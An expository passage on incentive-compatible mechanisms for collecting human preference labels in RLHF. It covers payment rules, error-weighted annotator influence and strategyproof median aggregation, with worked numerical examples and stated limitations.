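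*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses payments to make honest reporting each annotator's best strategy. Each annotator gives a probability for each answer and wants the group's combined opinion to be close to their own. The payment rule, which comes from auction theory, charges annotators for the harm their report does to everyone else.

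For example, suppose we measure harm by the squared distance between the average and each annotator's opinion. Three annotators think the chance that answer A is better is 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, so the average is 0.6. Without the first annotator it would be 0.45. The first annotator's report raises the other two's total squared distance from 0.005 to 0.050, so the first annotator pays 0.045. If they exaggerate and report 1.0, the average moves to 0.63, which is worth 0.019 to them because it is closer to their real opinion. But the charge rises by 0.022, so exaggerating leaves them worse off.

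Under Park and colleagues' rule, honesty is an annotator's best strategy whatever the others report, which is a stronger result than most in peer prediction. But the rule is hard to put into practice, because the company has to charge its annotators, or deduct the charge from their pay, and decide how many dollars a change in the group's opinion is worth to the annotators. The rule also doesn't discourage laziness, since an annotator who doesn't care about the model pays the least by reporting whatever they expect the average to be.

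Hao and Duan replace payments with influence. Their annotators give probabilities every week, and the developer combines them in a weighted average. It then observes which answers customers prefer and reduces each annotator's weight according to their error:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}}\,(1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error})$$

The squared error rewards honesty. Someone who believes customers will prefer A with probability 0.7 expects an error of 0.21 if they report 0.7, and 0.30 if they exaggerate and report 1. With five annotators and 100 weeks, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. By the end, an annotator who always reports such beliefs honestly has about three times the weight of one who always exaggerates.

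They prove that the total loss compared with relying on the best annotator from the start grows only with the square root of the number of weeks, so the average weekly loss shrinks towards zero. The weekly loss doesn't shrink towards zero with a simple average or a median. They confirm this in a simulation with randomly generated annotators and customers, not with real people.

The method requires data on what customers preferred for the same pairs. A developer with that data has less need for annotators. Annotators whose tastes differ from the customers' also lose influence, even if they are honest. The proof also assumes that annotators want as much weight as possible over the whole period. Someone who wants to change the model could build up weight by answering honestly, then lie in the last weeks, when they have little future influence to lose.

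Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without payments or feedback from customers, any strategyproof training method performs badly in some cases. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. With $k$ annotators, there are cases in which such a method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction, however much data it has.

The reason is a classic theorem about voting, by which a strategyproof rule must always follow one particular voter, always choose between the same two options, or be a lottery over rules of these two kinds. The other nine annotators may want the opposite of what the chosen one wants, and the two fixed options may both be bad. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies strategyproof rules that also choose the group's favourite outcome when everyone has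 the same preferences. One candidate rule picks an annotator at random and follows them.

These are worst cases, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a developer can do much better under extra assumptions. Their method estimates how much each annotator values each feature of an answer and takes the median for each feature. If five annotators put weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 on accuracy, the median is 3, and the fifth annotator can't raise it by claiming 100. Hao and Duan found that a median encourages lying in a setting where annotators want the developer to choose their own report. Here annotators want a model they like, and the fifth annotator can't get one by exaggerating.

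Because the developer only has estimates, the method also chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible weights. If $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of labels from each annotator, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$. The loss in average satisfaction is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the labelled pairs cover the possible answers. The first term falls as the developer adds annotators, but the second rises. To double the number of annotators without increasing the second term, each of them must label four times as many pairs, so the developer needs eight times as many labels in total.

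The method also requires that a model can have any combination of the features, but an answer can't be both very short and very detailed. A median can ignore a minority completely. If three of five annotators don't care whether medical answers include warnings, the median weight on warnings is zero, however strongly the other two feel.
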